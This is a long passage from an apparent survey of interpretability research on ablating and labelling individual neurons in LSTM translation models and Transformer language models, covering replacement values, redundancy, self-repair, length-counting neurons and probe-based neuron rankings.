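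The second neuron hardly varies, but zeroing shifts its value as much as it shifts the first neuron's. In the extreme case, a neuron could have the value 0.6 for every word of every sentence. It would carry no information, but zeroing it could still ruin translations because the decoder's weights would have adapted to that constant during training.

### Other replacement values

*Circuit Breaking* argues for using the mean because it is the best general estimate of an unknown value. But a neuron may never take its mean value. For example, a tense neuron that is +0.8 for half of the verbs and −0.8 for the rest has a mean of zero. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes the neuron's most common value instead. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the constant that minimizes the model's loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resampling, which takes the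 activations from another input, probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is a set of activations that actually occurs. Resampling also averages the effects of many replacements, whereas mean ablation measures the effect of one average replacement. In a non-linear model, these can differ a lot.

The choice of replacement value also determines what the ablation removes. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies across the data. In UN documents, for example, the formal style hardly varies. If a neuron's activation level reflected this style, replacing it with its mean over UN sentences would preserve the style, but setting it to zero would not.

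Position neurons need particular care when activations are replaced with means. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* computes a separate mean for each position in the text. If a neuron only tracks position, replacing its activations with these means would remove nothing. The same paper notes that if only one text in the sample reaches the last position, the mean there is just that text's own activation.

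Measurements of how much the choice matters disagree, even about whether zero is the harsh option:

- *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), the study that Dalvi and colleagues cite for their method, compared zero with the mean in image classifiers and found zero significantly less damaging. Units in such networks usually have zero as their inactive state, which isn't true of LSTM neurons.
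- *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) came to the opposite conclusion for attention heads and feed-forward blocks. With zeros it had to keep more parts of the model to maintain performance. The explanation it offers is that zeroing an irrelevant part can push later, relevant parts outside the range in which they normally work.
- *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tried zero, mean and resampling in two kinds of test on a Transformer. When it replaced the parts that a prediction seemed to need, the three results were within seven percentage points of each other. When it kept only those parts and replaced everything else, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampling.
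- *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) damaged the weights of a small Gemma model instead of its activations. Replacing weights with their overall mean gave nearly the same result as zero, as one would expect, since the mean was tiny compared with the weights it replaced.

Zeroing 50 neurons is more like the first test in *Through the Looking Glass* than the second, because most of the model stays intact. If the comparison holds, another replacement value might have changed the BLEU losses only moderately. This is uncertain because, for individual neurons, both translation studies report results only for zero. Repeating the main experiments with a second value is now an accepted check, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does so with the mean, on the grounds that zero is an arbitrary choice.

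Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these replacements on one scale. They take two matched inputs that differ in a single respect. If $m$ is the midpoint between a neuron's two activations, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the other input minus its activation on this one, then replacing the activation with $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

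A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, a dose of 0 stops it from distinguishing the two inputs, and a dose of −1 gives it the value it has for the other input.

For example, an imaginary tense neuron might be 0.9 for "publishes" and 0.5 for "published", with a midpoint of 0.7. Zeroing it gives a dose of −3.5 for the present-tense sentence and +3.5 for the past-tense one. In both sentences the neuron is now at 0, far below its normal past-tense value of 0.5, so the ablation has set it to an exaggerated past instead of removing tense. If the two values had been +0.8 and −0.8, the dose would have been 0 and zeroing would have removed tense as the experimenter intended.

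Mean ablation and resampling also have problems on this scale. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation was neutral on average, but the absolute dose reached 5.1 for pairs with a small contrast. With a balanced pool of inputs, resampling has a roughly even chance of leaving the neuron as it is or fully swapping it.

### Two neurons with the same job

Awkward replacement values can make a neuron look too important. Redundancy does the reverse. Let an output depend on two neurons through

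$$y = \max(a, b), \qquad a = b = 1$$

If $a = b = 1$ and $y = \max(a, b)$, setting either neuron to zero leaves $y = 1$, but setting both to zero gives $y = 0$. Each neuron appears to contribute nothing when tested alone, although together they determine the entire output. If $y = a \times b$ instead, testing them separately overstates their combined contribution, because setting either one to zero removes the whole output and the two losses add up to twice that output.

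When neurons are zeroed cumulatively, the loss attributed to each one depends on the order. Suppose the score drops only when neurons $a$ and $b$ are both zeroed. If $a$ is zeroed first, the whole loss is attributed to $b$. A sudden drop at the thirtieth neuron in a ranking therefore doesn't mean that neuron 30 is the vital one.

Ranking neurons by agreement between models helps somewhat with redundancy. If two neurons in one model are near copies, they correlate almost equally well with any neuron in another model. They therefore get similar scores and rank close together, so ablating more neurons in ranked order soon removes both. Testing neurons one by one would miss the pair. Redundancy may also partly explain why researchers could zero hundreds of neurons in multilingual BERT without any effect.

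In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) had the language model LLaMA3-8B spell words letter by letter and used an attribution score to find the neurons that influence each letter. Ablating the top 100 neurons for the first or second letter reduced accuracy only a little, and ablating the top 100 for the third or any later letter reduced it more. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that the neurons for later letters play a more critical role. But the first letter may have more backup. It had the largest number of influential neurons, so removing 100 leaves more substitutes. A classifier could also identify it more than 80% of the time from the model's input vector alone, before any of these neurons had acted. Hiraoka and Inui report no ablation of 100 random neurons, which would have shown how much of the loss is specific to the neurons they chose.

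### Later layers that soften the blow

In a Transformer, every layer after an ablation reads the altered vector and may respond to it differently. If the final output suffers less than the ablation's immediate effect would suggest, researchers call this self-repair. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) removed one layer at a time from models that predict entries in tables and measured the prediction after each remaining layer. It found self-repair in some cases, where performance dropped sharply right after the missing layer but largely recovered by the final one. In TabPFN 2.5, one of the models, performance typically did not recover from damage to the early layers.

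In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a possible cause in how language models normally work. They compared what each layer adds to the vector passing through the model with what the next layer adds. In five of the seven model families, these contributions tended to point in partly opposite directions, so each layer undid part of what the previous one had added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learns it. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

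If a later layer normally cancels part of what an earlier layer adds, ablating the earlier contribution has a smaller measured effect, even when nothing compensates for the loss. Suppose a layer adds 1.0 in some direction and the next layer responds by subtracting 0.3, which leaves 0.7. Removing the first contribution also removes the correction, which leaves 0, so the output loses 0.7 rather than 1.0.

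Ahmad and colleagues make this argument for individual neurons and for directions. In four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two neurons per model that carry more than half of the effect on a true-or-false judgement. They then varied the dose on these core neurons and measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the judgement. For 68 of the 81, the contribution followed a straight line with a clear slope:

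$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope $\gamma$ was negative for 52 of these 68 units. In the undamaged model, such a unit counteracts the core neurons, and its opposition weakens as their signal fades. On this account, the later unit responds to the core neurons in the same way throughout, even though its output shifts towards the correct answer after the ablation. Someone who compared only its output before and after might conclude that it had begun to compensate for the ablated neurons.

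The evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer, and we don't know whether any of it holds for translation. Ahmad and colleagues don't rule out units that become active only after an ablation, and the proportion of opposing units depends on how they selected the 81. Still, their explanation needs only simple arithmetic instead of a rather mysterious reaction, and a straight line through several doses is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison.

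This problem affects the LSTM studies less. Bau and colleagues zero neurons in the encoder's top layer, so no later encoder layer can compensate. The decoder can still make up for some of the loss using what it has learned about Spanish. After "El comité publicó su", it may well produce "informe" even if the vector for "report" is damaged, and BLEU counts that word as fully correct.

### Measuring one skill instead of everything

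A rough calculation shows how little BLEU changes when errors are rare. On a test set of 1,000 sentences of 25 words, a model that matches 70% of the reference's single words, 50% of its two-word runs, 38% of its three-word runs and 30% of its four-word runs would have a BLEU score of about 45. If an ablation made the verb disagree with its subject in 20 of those sentences, BLEU would fall by less than 0.3 points, even if every run containing those verbs had matched before. That is less than the loss from ablating the bottom 50 neurons in the study by Dalvi and colleagues.

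Lakretz and colleagues measured only whether a model gets the grammatical number of a verb right. They tested an existing LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia. In "the boy near the cars greets the guy", the verb must agree with "boy", not the nearer noun "cars". The model passes if it gives "greets" a higher probability than "greet" given the preceding words, so guessing would be right half of the time. They generated 600 sentences for each combination of sentence structure and grammatical number, then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and reran the test.

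Two units stood out, number 988 and number 776. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a dash where the loss was below 10%:

| Sentence | Intact model | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets the guy | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the car greets the guy | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2 | 54.2 | – |
| the boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0 | – | 48.0 |
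| the boys near the cars greet the guy | 99.0 | – | 78.3 |

Without unit 988, the model is close to guessing the verb's number when a plural noun comes between a singular subject and its verb. Removing unit 776 has the corresponding effect for plural subjects. This pattern is much more informative than a drop in BLEU. General damage to the model couldn't easily produce it, because removing either unit doesn't harm simple sentences or those that depend on the other unit.

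Lakretz and colleagues also explain how the two units keep the number in memory. An LSTM unit's memory stays constant as long as the gate that keeps old content, $f_t$, is near 1 and the gate that admits new content, $i_t$, is near 0. They found another unit, number 1150, that is active from the subject to the main verb, even across long insertions that contain other nouns and verbs. Its connections to the two number units are exceptionally strong, and they push $f_t$ up and $i_t$ down. While unit 1150 is active, the number units keep the subject's number, and the nouns in between don't change it. When its activity drops after the verb, the number units can store new content.

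The simple sentences are an example of the redundancy in $\max(a, b)$. No single ablation affected them, because other units also carry grammatical number over short distances. Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these units. A classifier trained to read the subject's number from them failed as soon as a second noun with a different number appeared, so they seem to hold the number of the most recent noun. Zeroing all ten together, with or without units 776 and 988, damaged the simple sentences significantly more than zeroing random groups of the same size, of which 1,000 were tested. The same model thus distributes number over several units at short distances but concentrates it in very few at long distances.

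Even a targeted test can fail to show what a unit does if its sentences are too easy or too mixed. On a standard set of agreement sentences from real text, zeroing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, but zeroing unit 988 had no comparable effect. The role of unit 988 became clear only with the constructed sentences, which separate singular from plural subjects and vary the noun between subject and verb.

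Later work applies the same principle on a larger scale. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers, each on English and one of 15 other languages. They used 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one grammatical and one ungrammatical, to find units that respond more strongly to the grammatical sentence. They then ablated these units and measured how the model's preference between the two sentences changed when a translation into the other language came first. They conclude that attention units in the deep layers, not the feed-forward ones, carry the other language's influence into English, a distinction that an overall quality score could not have shown.

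One could apply a test like that of Lakretz and colleagues to a translation model with little change, by comparing the probabilities the model gives to "publicó" and "publicaron" after "El comité", with and without a given neuron. But somebody has to decide what to test, and an agreement ranking doesn't show what its top neurons do.

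## What the highly ranked neurons respond to

The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to run ordinary sentences through the model, record the neuron's value at every word, and look for a property of the text that changes with it. Researchers did this with translation models before anyone had ranked their neurons, and length was one of the first properties they found.

### A neuron that counts letters

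Older statistical translation systems favoured short outputs, so their builders had to add a bonus for every word. Neural models produce translations of about the right length without this bonus. Shi, Knight and Yuret (2016), in *Why Neural Translations are the Right Length*, looked for the neurons responsible.

They started with a toy problem. An LSTM with only four neurons had to read a string of a's and b's and write out the same string. It trained on 2,500 random strings of up to nine letters. The model had no attention, so everything the decoder knew about the string had to fit into the encoder's final state. With so few neurons, Shi and colleagues could plot the values for many strings and work out what each neuron recorded:

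- Neuron 1 holds the length as a negative number. After seven letters its value may be −6.99.
- Neuron 2 holds the number of b's minus the number of a's, plus 1 if the string ends in a.
- Neuron 3 is below 1 if the string starts with b. Otherwise it holds the number of a's at the start.
- Neuron 4 is harder to sum up. It is positive for strings made up only of b's (a final a is allowed), and otherwise varies with both the length and the balance of letters.

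Neuron 1's value falls by about 1 for each letter the model reads and rises by about 1 for each letter it writes. When the value returns to zero, the probability of the end marker rises sharply and the model stops. On strings of up to 14 letters, the model sometimes confused an a with a b but always got the length right. Given 28 b's, it wrote 27, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the steps not being exactly 1.

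The LSTM equations suggest why the result is too short rather than too long. The values here are those of the memory cell $c$, not the activation $h$. To fall by exactly 1, the cell would have to keep all its old content ($f_t = 1$) and add exactly −1. A standard LSTM can come very close to both limits but never reach them. The cell therefore falls by slightly less than 1 per letter and loses a little of the count at every step, and both effects bring the count back to zero early.

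A researcher who recorded only activations, not cell values, might not recognize such a neuron as a counter. The activation depends on $\tanh(c)$, which barely changes between four letters (−0.999) and seven (−1.000). It changes quickly only near the end of the count, from −0.96 with two letters left to −0.76 with one and 0 with none, which probably helps the model stop abruptly.

### From 4 neurons to 1,000

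Shi and colleagues then trained an English–French model on 12 million sentence pairs, with two layers of 1,000 neurons each. They ran test sentences through the encoder and recorded every memory cell at each of 143,379 words, along with the number of words read so far. They tried to predict this number from a weighted sum of cells, and measured the fit with

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (y_t - \hat{y}_t)^2}{\sum_t (y_t - \bar{y})^2}$$

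where $y_t$ is the true number, $\hat{y}_t$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average. A perfect prediction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0.

| Cells used in the prediction | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| the 10 best individual predictors | 0.868 | 0.947 |
| 10 that predict well together | 0.969 | 0.958 |
| all 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.981 |

No single neuron in this model is as exact as neuron 1 in the toy. The best one in the second layer, neuron 109, has an $R^2$ of 0.894, which still leaves a typical error of $\sqrt{1-R^2}$ times the standard deviation of the true values. If the word counts had a standard deviation of 10, neuron 109 would typically be off by 3.3 words and the whole layer by 1.4. Seven well-chosen neurons together reach an $R^2$ of 0.955, which would give an error of about 2.1 words.

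The best individual predictors of length also carry much of the same information. In the second layer, the top ten together predict length no better than neuron 109 and three others chosen to complement it. In the first layer, the ten best together reach only 0.868, so no single neuron there can match neuron 109, although the first layer as a whole predicts length more accurately than the second. The model therefore concentrates information about length in a few neurons in the second layer and spreads it more widely in the first.

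For the decoder, Shi and colleagues show neurons 109 and 334 on one sample sentence. The two behave similarly but not identically. As the sentence finishes, the probability of the end marker jumps from about $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-4}$ to 0.998. They conclude that these neurons contribute, along with others, to the decision to stop, rather than acting as a simple switch. This is plausible, but they report no ablation to test it, and any neuron that drifts steadily over a sentence will correlate with the number of words read, whether or not the decoder uses it.

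Two of the three researchers returned to the subject four years later. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) reason that length-counting neurons should keep the probability of the end marker low until the right moment. But when they had Transformers search very widely, keeping 512 candidate translations at a time, about half of the test translations between German and English were empty, even though the training data contained no empty translations. Between Japanese and Chinese, 1% to 3% were empty.

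Shi, Xiao and Knight found two causes of empty translations. One is label smoothing, which trains the model to give each correct word slightly less than full probability. These reductions add up over a sentence, lowering the log probability of a 20-word translation from German from about −8.0 to −10.2. The empty translation consists only of the end marker, and its log probability with smoothing is −9.4, so it scores higher than the full translation. The other cause is that every sentence ends with the same marker, which makes the marker somewhat likely at any position, including the first. When the researchers gave each sentence length its own end marker, the share of empty translations from German to English fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

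A log probability of −9.4 is about 1 in 12,000, low enough that a model choosing one word at a time would practically never stop there. So length control works in normal use but fails when the search compares whole translations. The 2020 experiments used Transformers and didn't measure individual neurons, so they don't directly test the LSTM counters. But they suggest that even an accurate internal count wouldn't guarantee the right length, because the probability of stopping also depends on other things. Shi, Xiao and Knight also summarize the earlier result as a single neuron that counts down and back up, which is true of the toy model but overstates the finding for the model with 1,000 neurons per layer.

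Language models seem to spread information about length across more units. In *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025) had models write summaries and trained a small network to predict how many tokens a model had written so far. From the whole output of the second layer's attention, the $R^2$ was as high as 0.99. In Llama-2-13B-Chat, the best of the 5,120 single entries of that output reached only 0.11 with a plain prompt, 0.38 when the prompt spelled out the lengths, and at most 0.42 after fine-tuning. These single-entry scores are all far below that of neuron 109, even though a small network can pick up more complicated relationships than a weighted sum can.

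Moon and colleagues also changed the values of the entries, which Shi and colleagues had not done. Multiplying the entries most related to length by a negative number made summaries longer, and with the most explicit prompt, a positive multiplier made them shorter. Doing the same to the least related entries had little effect. Moon and colleagues report that the entries they found using summaries also affected length in translation. In models with grouped-query attention, the method did not control length without fine-tuning.

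### Position or word

The number of words read so far is also the current word's position in the sentence, and many of the neurons that Bau and colleagues rank highly follow it. To measure this, they sort the words of the test set into groups, by position or by word, and calculate how much of a neuron's variance the grouping removes:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum_g p_g\,\sigma_g^2}{\sigma^2}$$

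Here $p_g$ is the share of words in group $g$, $\sigma_g^2$ is the neuron's variance within that group, and $\sigma^2$ is its variance over all words. If a neuron had one fixed value for every "the", another for every "of", and so on, the word would explain 100% of its variance. Gurnee and colleagues use the same formula with two groups, for labels such as "contains a digit". These are some neurons from an English–Spanish model:

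| Neuron | Explained by position | Explained by word | Description by Bau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 464 | 92% | 10% | position |
| 260 | 0.71% | 94% | conjunctions such as "and" and "or" |
| 124 | 77% | 48% | position |
| 221 | 1% | 30% | noun phrases |
| 49 | 11% | 6.1% | several words after "and" or "or" |

Neurons 464 and 260 are the clear cases. The two shares for neuron 124 add up to 125%, which is possible because position and word are related. Many sentences start with "The" and nearly all end with a full stop, so a word partly predicts its position. Neither property explains much of the activity of neuron 49, which responds to a word that came a little earlier.

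Small values in the word column may be due to chance. A word that occurs only once in the test set has no variance within its group, so the formula counts the neuron's activation on that word as fully explained. Even if a neuron varied at random, word identity would explain about $(G-1)/(N-1)$ of its variance in a text of $N$ words, $G$ of them different, which is 10% for 5,000 different words in a text of 50,000. Neuron 464's 10% may therefore not reflect any response to words.

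The kinds of neurons that rank highest depend heavily on the ranking method. Bau and colleagues describe 13 of MinCorr's top 20 neurons as position neurons, compared with four for MaxCorr and seven for LinReg. Of the top 20 SVCCA directions, only the first responds to position, and most of the others respond to particular words.

MinCorr favours information that is stored in a single neuron in every model. Position is a good candidate because it is one simple number and is as necessary for an auto-encoder as for a translation model. LinReg and SVCCA also find information that is spread over many neurons. Bau and colleagues suggest that this makes them suited to finding information about words, because a word has several linguistic properties at once.

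The second pattern may have a simpler explanation. All the encoders read the same English words, so if a neuron depends only on the current word, a regression can predict it from any other encoder whose 500 activations still identify that word. The neuron will get an excellent LinReg score even if the way it groups words doesn't help translation.

Transformers also have position neurons. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) found neurons in language models that never activate beyond the first few tokens, whatever the text. It then searched for others using mutual information, which measures how much the position reveals about whether a neuron is active. Gurnee and colleagues applied this procedure to GPT-2 and found position neurons concentrated in the first three layers and neurons for single words mostly in the first two. The position neurons are a little surprising, because GPT-2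 receives a separate vector for each position as part of its input, whereas an LSTM has to work out the position itself.

### Brackets, tense and noun phrases

For grammatical properties, Bau and colleagues test how well a single neuron's activation predicts a label. They use a Gaussian mixture model, which in its simplest form fits one bell curve to the activations of the words with each label. If $\pi_k$ is the share of words with label $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of their activations, then a word with activation $x$ has label $k$ with probability

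$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{\pi_k\, N(x;\mu_k,\sigma_k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\, N(x;\mu_j,\sigma_j)}$$

where $N$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$. The classifier picks the most probable label. Imagine a neuron that averages 0.6 inside brackets and −0.2 outside, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3, in a text where one word in ten is inside. An activation of 0.5 gets the label "inside". An activation of 0.3 gets the label "outside", even though it is closer to 0.6 than to −0.2, because words outside brackets are so much more common.

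When one label is rare, the percentage of correct answers is misleading. In this text a classifier that always answered "outside" would be right 90% of the time. Bau and colleagues therefore mostly report $F_1$, which combines precision (the share of flagged words that are correct) and recall (the share of correct words that the classifier flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

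If 100 words are in brackets and the classifier flags 120, 66 of them correctly, precision is 0.55, recall is 0.66 and $F_1$ is 0.6.

That is close to a typical result for the parenthesis neurons, which are positive inside parentheses, brackets or quotation marks and negative outside. In 13 of the 15 translation models, the best neuron has an $F_1$ between 0.54 and 0.76, while the second-best reaches only 0.25 to 0.44. Labeling every word as inside would score 0.18 if one word in ten were inside, and less if fewer were. Most of the models therefore seem to encode this property largely in one neuron.

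Two models, one English–French and one English–Arabic, have no clear parenthesis neuron. Their best neurons score 0.37 and 0.38, and the runners-up are only 0.02 behind. The other two English–French models have the same design and translate the same kind of text, but they have clear parenthesis neurons, with scores of 0.60 and 0.61. Models trained for the same task can therefore differ in whether they localize a property. In MaxCorr's agreement ranking, the parenthesis neuron is in the top 40 in all 13 models that have a clear one, while the best neurons in the other two models rank 140th and 119th.

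The tense neuron in the English–Arabic model is less clear-cut. It tends to be positive for present-tense verbs such as "recognizes" and "recalls" and negative for past-tense ones such as "published" and "disbursed". It generally has closer counterparts in the other translation models than in the auto-encoders. Its $F_1$ is 0.56, but Bau and colleagues give no baseline. That score would be strong if the test included all words and few were past-tense verbs, but if it included only verbs and half were in the past tense, always answering "past" would score 0.67.

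The neuron also gives weakly positive values to "videos" and "punishments", presumably because of the final -s. The model builds its word vectors from characters, so a neuron could identify the tense of many verbs from endings such as -ed and -es alone. Bau and colleagues point out that the neuron also gets "held" right, and take this as a sign that it uses context. It may, but "held" is common in UN documents, and the model could have learned that particular word. Verbs like "put" and "set", which look the same in both tenses, would be a better test. The examples also include "commemorate" as a present-tense verb, although it is an infinitive in the sentence ("to commemorate the tenth anniversary"), so the neuron may distinguish past forms from all other verb forms.

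For noun phrases, the classifier labels each word as beginning a phrase, continuing one, or falling outside one. The best neuron in each model is right 64% to 79% of the time. These accuracies also need a baseline, but Bau and colleagues don't report how common the three labels are. In an English–Spanish model, the best neuron is positive on the first word of a phrase and negative on the rest.

The scores differ by target language, though the paper doesn't comment on this. Models that translate into Spanish, French or Arabic reach 69% to 79%, and those that translate into Russian or Chinese reach 64% to 68%. Only the first three languages have a definite article, and a model that has to place one may have more use for a neuron that marks where a noun phrase starts. This is only a guess, based on three models per language.

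The neuron for list items shows the advantage of searching for important neurons without labels. Its activation is strongly negative for numbers that open a sentence, as in the numbered paragraphs of a UN resolution. It does not respond strongly to numbers in the middle of a sentence or to other words at the start. Researchers would be unlikely to think of training a classifier for this combination. MaxCorr ranked the neuron highly, and Bau and colleagues noticed the pattern when they looked at its activations.

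The rest of the catalogue for one English–Spanish model includes a neuron that detects plural nouns with an $F_1$ of 0.87 and another that tracks the gender of Spanish nouns. The gender neuron is in the encoder, the part of the model that reads English, even though English nouns have no grammatical gender. Its activation is very positive for "islands" and "measures", which are feminine in Spanish, and very negative for "principles" and "aspects", which are masculine. This is fairly good evidence that the target language shapes the encoder.

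The top 20 lists for MaxCorr, MinCorr and LinReg contain 40 different neurons, seven of which are labelled "unknown" in at least one list. Neurons 332 and 324 are both "unknown", but the current word explains 83% and 81% of their variance, so they respond quite consistently to certain words. The researchers couldn't find a name for the set. The labels also depend on judgement. Neuron 228 is "unknown" in the MaxCorr list and "possibly determiners" in the LinReg list, though both lists give the same five example tokens ("'s", "the", "this", "on" and "that").

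### How far to trust the descriptions

Most of these descriptions come from two simple methods. One, visualization, colours each word of a text by the neuron's activation, usually red for positive and blue for negative. The other lists the words or sentences with the most extreme activations so that people can look for what they have in common. Sajjad and colleagues recommend combining the two, so that people need to inspect only the parts of a text that activate a neuron.

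A list of a neuron's most extreme activations leaves out the middle of the range, where most words are. It also makes it easy to choose a label that is too narrow. One neuron in the catalogue responds to years such as "2015", but also to "7439th" and "10.15". Bau and colleagues call it an approximate year detector, though "four digits" would fit all of these examples.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how well such labels still apply to different text. They took neurons from BERT's final layer and found the ten sentences that activated each one most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each list on its own would have supported a confident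 label.

This was not an isolated case. Across four text collections, the neurons they checked showed 2.5 different patterns on average. The researchers also included two controls and labelled the sentences without knowing which were which:

| Ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| top sentences for a neuron | 80% |
| top sentences for a random direction | 82% |
| random sentences | 14% |

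Random sentences rarely seemed to share a pattern, so the patterns were mostly real. But random directions showed patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related ones. They also found some neurons whose activation rose or fell steadily with the frequency of a particular word in all four collections, so some meanings carry over from one collection to another. The result may apply less to Bau and colleagues' neurons, because the BERT neurons in this study summarize whole sentences, while the LSTM values belong to single words. Bau and colleagues' percentages of variance and classifier scores also cover the full test set, not just the extremes.

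Those scores all come from UN documents, which are highly formulaic. Bau and colleagues hand-picked the neurons they illustrate, but they show the list-item neuron on the first ten sentences of the test set, which is a fair way to choose examples. Three of the ten are numbered paragraphs, which open with the present-tense verbs "Recognizes", "Reiterates" and "Supports". In such a text, a neuron for present-tense verbs would look much like a neuron for the opening verbs of resolutions. Running the same models on novels or news reports would separate the two, but Bau and colleagues report no such test.

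Even a correct description of what a neuron responds to shows only an association. A neuron can be positive inside every pair of parentheses without the decoder using it to place them. The ablation results don't settle whether the decoder uses such neurons, because they come from groups of neurons, and the most damaging groups often contain more position neurons than grammatical ones. Zeroing MinCorr's top 50 neurons lowers BLEU about as much as zeroing MaxCorr's or LinReg's, yet 13 of MinCorr's top 20 neurons track position, and the parenthesis neurons rank 34th or lower. Nandan and colleagues likewise suspect that the most damaging universal neurons in GPT-2, those in the first layer, carry low-level information.

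Losing position information would plausibly ruin a translation, since the decoder's attention has to move through the source sentence in a sensible order. A large drop in BLEU is therefore not evidence that the model relies on its neurons for brackets or noun phrases. To test this directly, one could zero one parenthesis neuron and count how many closing brackets disappear from the translations.

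## Ranking neurons with labelled grammar, and two faults in the method

An agreement ranking finds neurons first, and people then have to work out what those neurons respond to. Dalvi and colleagues also tried the reverse, which they call linguistic correlation analysis. They start from a property with known labels, such as part of speech, train a probe to predict it from the encoder's activations, and rank the neurons by the weights the probe gives them.

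### From labels to a ranking

Dalvi and colleagues ran 20,000 source sentences from the training data through a finished translation encoder and recorded about 2,000 activations for each word. Automatic taggers supplied the parts of speech. The probe is a logistic regression, which has one weight for every combination of neuron and label. If $z_i$ is the vector of activations for word $i$ and $\theta_l$ is the list of weights for label $l$, the probability of that label is

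$$P_\theta(l \mid z_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

Training looks for the weights that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(l_i \mid z_i) + \lambda_1 \|\theta\|_1 + \lambda_2 \|\theta\|_2^2$$

The sum over words is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The other two terms, together called an elastic net, penalize large weights. The L1 term uses $\|\theta\|_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 term uses $\|\theta\|_2^2$, the sum of their squares.

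The two penalties favour different rankings. The L1 penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight is, so it sets many weights to exactly zero and leaves a short list of neurons. The L2 penalty pushes less as a weight shrinks, so it rarely removes a neuron completely, but it spreads weight across similar neurons. If two neurons are exact copies and the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them, the L1 penalty is 1 whether one neuron has all the weight or each has half. The L2 penalty is 1 in the first case and 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 in the second. With L1 alone, the ranking might include one copy and miss the other. Dalvi and colleagues use both penalties because they expect some properties to depend on single neurons and others on groups.

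They chose $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0.00001$ after trying a range of values on English parts of speech. With no penalty, the probe was 94.0% accurate. An L1 penalty of 0.001 reduced this to 82.8%, while an L2 penalty of the same size reduced it only to 93.7%. At equal settings, the L1 penalty pulls weights below 0.5 in magnitude toward zero more strongly than the L2 penalty does.

To rank neurons for a single label, Dalvi and colleagues sort them by the absolute value of their weights. To merge the rankings of all labels into one, they use a threshold that rises in steps. At each step they take the top neurons for every label until these account for the required share of that label's total weight, and add any neurons that are not yet in the merged ranking. Here is an invented case with two labels and four neurons:

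| Neuron | Weight for "noun" | Share | Weight for "verb" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 60% | 1 | 10% |
| B | −2 | 20% | 2 | 20% |
| C | 1.5 | 15% | −4 | 40% |
| D | 0.5 | 5% | 3 | 30% |

With steps of 25 percentage points, the merging goes like this:

1. At 25%, "noun" needs only A and "verb" needs only C. Both enter the ranking together.
2. At 50%, A is still enough for "noun", but "verb" now needs C and D. D enters.
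3. At 75%, "noun" needs A and B, and "verb" needs C, D and B. B enters.

The final order is A and C, then D, then B. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that the merging gives every label the same number of places. If one label had ten important neurons and another had two, each label would fill five of the first ten places, so three unimportant neurons would rank above five important ones. The procedure in Dalvi and colleagues' paper doesn't give labels equal places, since "verb" above contributes two neurons at 50% and "noun" only one, but their code may differ. Antverg and Belinkov instead average each neuron's absolute weights over all labels, which would put B (2.0) ahead of D (1.75).

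A weight also depends on how much a neuron's activation varies. A neuron that varies half as much as another needs twice the weight to have the same effect on the probe, so it ranks higher without carrying more information. The penalties work against this by discouraging large weights. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, and mention a 2021 proposal to put all neurons on the same scale before training any probe. Dalvi and colleagues rank neurons from both encoder layers together and do not describe doing this.

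### What a tenth of the neurons can do

Dalvi and colleagues checked the English part-of-speech ranking in two ways. They first kept the trained probe and set all activations to zero except those of the top or bottom 10% of neurons, about 200 each. They then trained a new probe on each set alone.

| Neurons available | Original probe, all other neurons zeroed | New probe trained on these neurons |
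|---|---|---|
| all | 93.5% | – |
| top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |

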